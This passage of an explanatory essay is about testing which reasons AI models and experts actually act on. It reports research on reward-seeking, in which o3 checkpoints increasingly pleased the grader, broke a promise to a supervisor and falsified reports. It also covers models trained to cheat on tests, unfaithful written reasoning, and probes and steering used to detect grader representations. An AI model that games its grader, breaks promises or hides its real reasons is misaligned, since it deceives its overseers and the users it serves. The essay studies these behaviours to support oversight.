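The same gap would remain with a human expert. Suppose a student gives "decline" a 50 per cent chance for a patient who is unlikely to survive and has refused ventilation. One explanation cites the prognosis and another cites the refusal, and each raises the chance to 95 per cent. Both have a gain of 0.64, so the scores don't show which one gives the doctor's actual reason. Even an explanation with a higher gain might only cite something that accompanies the real reason, such as the patient's age. The score measures how much an explanation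 improves the student's prediction of a decision the doctor had already made.

### Conflicts between professional commitments

Yuan proposes a richer account of what lies behind an expert's action, the Expert Identity Cognition Model. It starts from the constraints of a situation, *C*, and the expert's commitments, *I*, such as a carver's loyalty to tradition or to self-expression. When the expert can't satisfy all the commitments at once, they conflict, and Yuan calls this conflict a tension, *T*. Over time, the expert settles such conflicts into stable priorities, or values, *V*, which lead to the action, *A*:

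*T* = *f*(*C*, *I*), *V* = *g*(*T*), *A* = *h*(*V*)

The consent doctor, for example, might be committed both to respecting patients' choices and to sparing them pointless suffering. These commitments conflict when a patient with almost no chance of survival wants ventilation. Another doctor might ventilate the same patient without feeling any conflict. The two doctors' records would be identical, but the first doctor might decide differently if the treatment became slightly more painful. An interviewer could look for such a conflict by asking what the doctor was reluctant to give up.

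Yuan illustrates the model with two invented jade carvers and 12 kinds of stone, which differ in their cracks, colour and shape. One carver works with a stone's irregularities, and the other corrects them. When a stone is badly cracked, the first treats the crack as a natural feature and the second treats it as a defect. On average, their actions differed at 68 per cent of steps. But Yuan gave the carvers opposite priorities, so this shows only that the model can represent such a disagreement.

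Nobody has tested the model on real experts. It has no standard procedure for identifying an expert's tensions from interviews or records, and it does not specify the functions *f*, *g* and *h*. Without limits on those functions, almost any set of commitments could fit an expert's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with goals and planners. A fair test would record an expert's commitments first, use them to predict decisions the expert had not yet made, and compare the predictions with those of a model that had only the expert's past decisions.

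## Testing which reason a model acts on

When two reasons supported the same action in every training example, a developer can find out which one a model acts on by testing it on cases where they support different actions. In the doctors' table, these cases are the patients in the two empty cells, for whom the four rules that fit the records give different answers.

| The model declines ventilation when | Survival unlikely, patient wants ventilation | Survival likely, patient refuses |
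|---|---|---|
| **Survival is unlikely** | Declines | Ventilates |
| **The patient refuses** | Ventilates | Declines |
| **Both are true** | Ventilates | Ventilates |
| **Either is true** | Declines | Declines |

One patient in each cell is not enough, because a chart contains other details. If the patient who is unlikely to survive is also ninety, the model may be declining because of age. The developer therefore needs to change one entry at a time. Suppose a model declines ventilation for 80 of 100 patients with a poor prognosis. The developer edits the same charts to give a good prognosis and changes nothing else. If the model now declines for only 30, the prognosis has a large effect on its decisions. If the model is not also acting on age, changing only the ages should make little difference. A doctor would soon tire of near-identical charts and would remember the earlier ones, but a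 developer can run a model on thousands of them without it remembering any of the others.

This shows which considerations affect the model's decisions. To find out whether they also affect the doctor's, the developer has to compare the two sets of decisions on some of the same charts.

### Serving people or pleasing the grader

Some reasons are harder to vary than a line in a chart. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what people want, a model that tries to serve people behaves like one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. Researchers from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI call the second tendency *reward-seeking* and have developed a way to measure it (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

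They could have stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. When they tried it, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. They therefore changed what models had learned about the grader beforehand:

1. They picked a harmless feature of computer code, such as single or double quotation marks.
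2. They had a language model write thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals. In these, the grader rewards one option and another party, such as users, prefers the other.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared their code.

The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The two parties' preferences also had to conflict, because in early trials, where the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it. A model that used double quotation marks because the grader rewarded them might have assumed that users liked them too.

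The researchers measured the difference between the two copies as

gap = logit *R*₁ − logit *R*₂, where logit *R* = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*))

*R*₁ is how often a copy uses the feature when the grader rewards it and the other party opposes it, and *R*₂ is how often it does so when their preferences are swapped. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The logarithm keeps the measure useful when a model nearly always or almost never uses a feature, since the raw percentages then have little room to change.

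Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the four was the model OpenAI released. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not just become more responsive to authority. The size of the increase varied, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

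The researchers then ran a test about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete its task without that tool.

| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| **Early version of o3** | 40% | 24% |
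| **Late version of o3** | 87% | 9% |

On the logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A model that served its developers would have broken the promise less often when the leadership wanted honesty, but the late version broke it far more often. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test mostly identified the right party. However, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because its training had been too weak. This makes the absolute size of a gap hard to interpret, but a bias in the documents would affect early and late versions alike, so it can't easily explain the increase. The test also found larger gaps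 in two models after Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained them in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. For one feature of the code, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. If the test finds no gap in a new model, that may be because the model didn't learn what the documents say.

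A hospital can teach a model to put patients' wishes before prognosis by adding patients from the empty cells to its training data. Adding more cases can't teach a model to put patients before the grader, because the same grader scores the new cases. When the grader is right, a model that predicts the grader perfectly gets the same score as one that does what the patient needs, and when the grader is wrong, it gets a higher score. Training may still produce a model that serves people, for instance because it started out that way, but the scores never favour it over one that predicts the grader perfectly.

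### Right verdicts from familiar text

A language model can also give the right verdict because its training text discussed a similar case. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and others, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Performance is giving morally acceptable answers, and competence is giving them because of the considerations that make them right. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises what Haas and others call the *facsimile problem*: a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments. For example, a model might recommend respecting a patient's refusal in a textbook case, but overlook the refusal of a patient who pushes a mask away.

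According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, some of the tests that Haas and others propose would use cases unlikely to appear in models' training data, such as an artificial insemination that leaves a family with very unusual relationships. Others would repeat a case in different words and formats, because models sometimes give opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

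A third kind changes one detail at a time, as with the charts. Some changes should affect the verdict, such as adding that a man lied to his wife to keep her surprise party secret, while others should not, such as moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday. A model needs to handle both correctly, because one that gave the same verdict on every lie would still pass when the change was irrelevant.

Models have often failed tests like these. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, a paper otherwise sceptical of such criticism, cites work by Shaw and others in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then resembled people's less closely, though the drop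 varied between models. Some of the original resemblance may therefore have depended on familiar wording.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify the morally relevant features of a situation. They argue that most published scenarios make these features obvious by leaving out irrelevant details and using loaded words such as "steal". They had six models and a group of lay people list the relevant features of 12 published scenarios, weight those features and reach a conclusion. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn their choices into scores.

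Four of the six models beat the lay people at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a lead of 0.33, which means assessors would prefer its answer to the lay people's about 58 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 unpublished scenarios that contained irrelevant details and less loaded language. On these, no model beat the lay people at identifying relevant features, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last, and assessors would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time.

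This fits the facsimile problem, but the new scenarios differed from the old ones in several ways, so the drop may come from the irrelevant details, the plainer language or the models' unfamiliarity with the scenarios. The researchers also compared the best of several human answers to each scenario with each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people in the second experiment, which could mean that the assessors didn't recognise expert reasoning. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

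Researchers also need an answer key for such tests, and using a language model to write or apply it assumes that the model already has the ability they are trying to measure. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes to avoid this by checking only whether a model picks out the same moral features after irrelevant changes to a case. This makes testing much easier, but a model that always listed "harm" and "fairness" would pass without responding to anything in the case.

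### Poor reasoning or poor tests

Researchers disagree about how much such failures reveal. *MoReBench* (2025) tests models on moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models missed many of these points, but Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, blame the test. Lazar had also worked on Kilov and colleagues' more pessimistic study.

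Their main objection is that the philosophers listed everything relevant, while the models wrote an ordinary analysis, which can reasonably leave things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore also asked models to write lists for 100 of the dilemmas.

| Share of the philosophers' points covered | In the model's list | In its ordinary analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 89% | 71% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 88% | 68% |
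| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 84% | 72% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 86% | 54% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 81% | 54% |

Across 11 models, points listed only by a model outnumbered points listed only by the philosophers by 2.26 to 1. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

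This is good evidence that the original scores understated models' knowledge of moral considerations, but weaker evidence about their judgement. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered nearly as many points as Gemini 2.5 Pro when writing a list, so listing considerations seems to be easy. The larger models did better when they had to write an analysis, which involves choosing and organising the points. Zhu and Lazar accept that these are different tasks.

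Neither task establishes which consideration a model acts on. Both doctors could list prognosis and consent as relevant and still disagree about whom to ventilate. A model could likewise produce an excellent list of considerations and then base its decision on the patient's age.

### Comparing stated reasons with choices

A simple check is whether a model's stated reasons at least match what it does. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. They used language models to sort the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages contained 86 per cent of the models' answers, compared with about 20 per cent of people's.

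The stage of a model's reasoning was strongly associated with the action it chose, at 0.61 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often appealed to high principles while choosing actions that the researchers linked to lower stages. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained to reason.

It is unclear how much of this mismatch is real inconsistency. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can reach the same decision for reasons at different stages. In one of the six dilemmas, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife's life. Someone could appeal to universal principles either to defend the theft or to condemn it, so the choice alone isn't enough to identify the stage of their reasoning.

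Rakshit, Zhang and Shen made a more direct comparison in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026). For each of 4,941 requests for advice, they asked GPT-4o whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement. They then had it give the advice twice, once straight away and once after reasoning in writing, and used other language models to label the values in each answer. They tested three more models on about a tenth of the requests. The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values on those requests, where 1 is a perfect match.

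| | Advice straight away | Advice after written reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The match was better than chance but far from close, and written reasoning made it slightly worse in three of the four models. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. When the researchers added a step to correct mismatches, rewriting the finished advice worked better than rewriting the reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning only weakly influenced the advice.

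These scores probably exaggerate the inconsistency. A good adviser may consider ambition and then advise someone to put their family first, without mentioning ambition again. Also, the language models that did the labelling agreed only moderately well with human labellers (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

Even if a model's stated reasons matched its choices perfectly, that would not show that the reasons led to the choices. The model could choose an answer first and then write a reason to fit it, much as people have explained why they chose photographs they had not actually chosen. Training can encourage this, because graders and human judges reward answers that sound well reasoned.

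Kasat and colleagues cite two studies that found such mismatches. Turpin and others (2023) showed that models' written reasoning can systematically misrepresent what caused their answers. Chen and others (2025) found that this still happens in models trained to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

A developer who relies on a model's written reasoning could miss some of the reasons it acts on. In Højmark and colleagues' transcripts of tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

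Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, evaluate models as assistants that help people think through moral problems, and point out that an argument can be valid wherever it came from. A doctor can still use a model's written argument by checking it before deciding. But if the model makes the decision itself, a sound argument doesn't guarantee that its next decision will follow the same principle. Developers do better to treat the stated reason as a prediction they can test. If a model attributes its decision to the patient's refusal, a developer can delete the refusal from the chart and see whether the decision changes.

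### Evidence from inside the network

Developers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A *probe* is a simple program that learns to detect a particular idea in these numbers. Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's published findings about its own model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's activations detected signs that it was representing a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

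A probe shows that a model represents an idea, but not that the idea affects its decisions. A model could represent a patient's refusal of ventilation and still base its decision on prognosis. To test whether an idea affects behaviour, researchers can strengthen or weaken its representation while the model runs, which they call *steering*. When Anthropic weakened the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it received less reward in training. This is evidence that the representation helped produce the rewarded behaviour, regardless of what the model wrote.

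On the ward, a developer could train a probe to distinguish notes that record a refusal from notes that don't, then weaken the representation it finds when the model considers patients who are likely to survive but refuse ventilation. If the model switches from declining to ventilating, the refusal probably mattered. Deleting the refusal from the notes should have the same effect. If only one of these changes affects the decision, the probe may have found something else, such as the word "refused", or weakening the representation may have disturbed other parts of the model's calculation.

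Probes usually need labelled examples, which makes them hard to use on tacit knowledge. A developer can label refusals because the notes record them. If a doctor responds to a patient's resigned manner without realising it, nobody will have labelled that cue, and a model that receives only the chart may have no representation of it for a probe to find.
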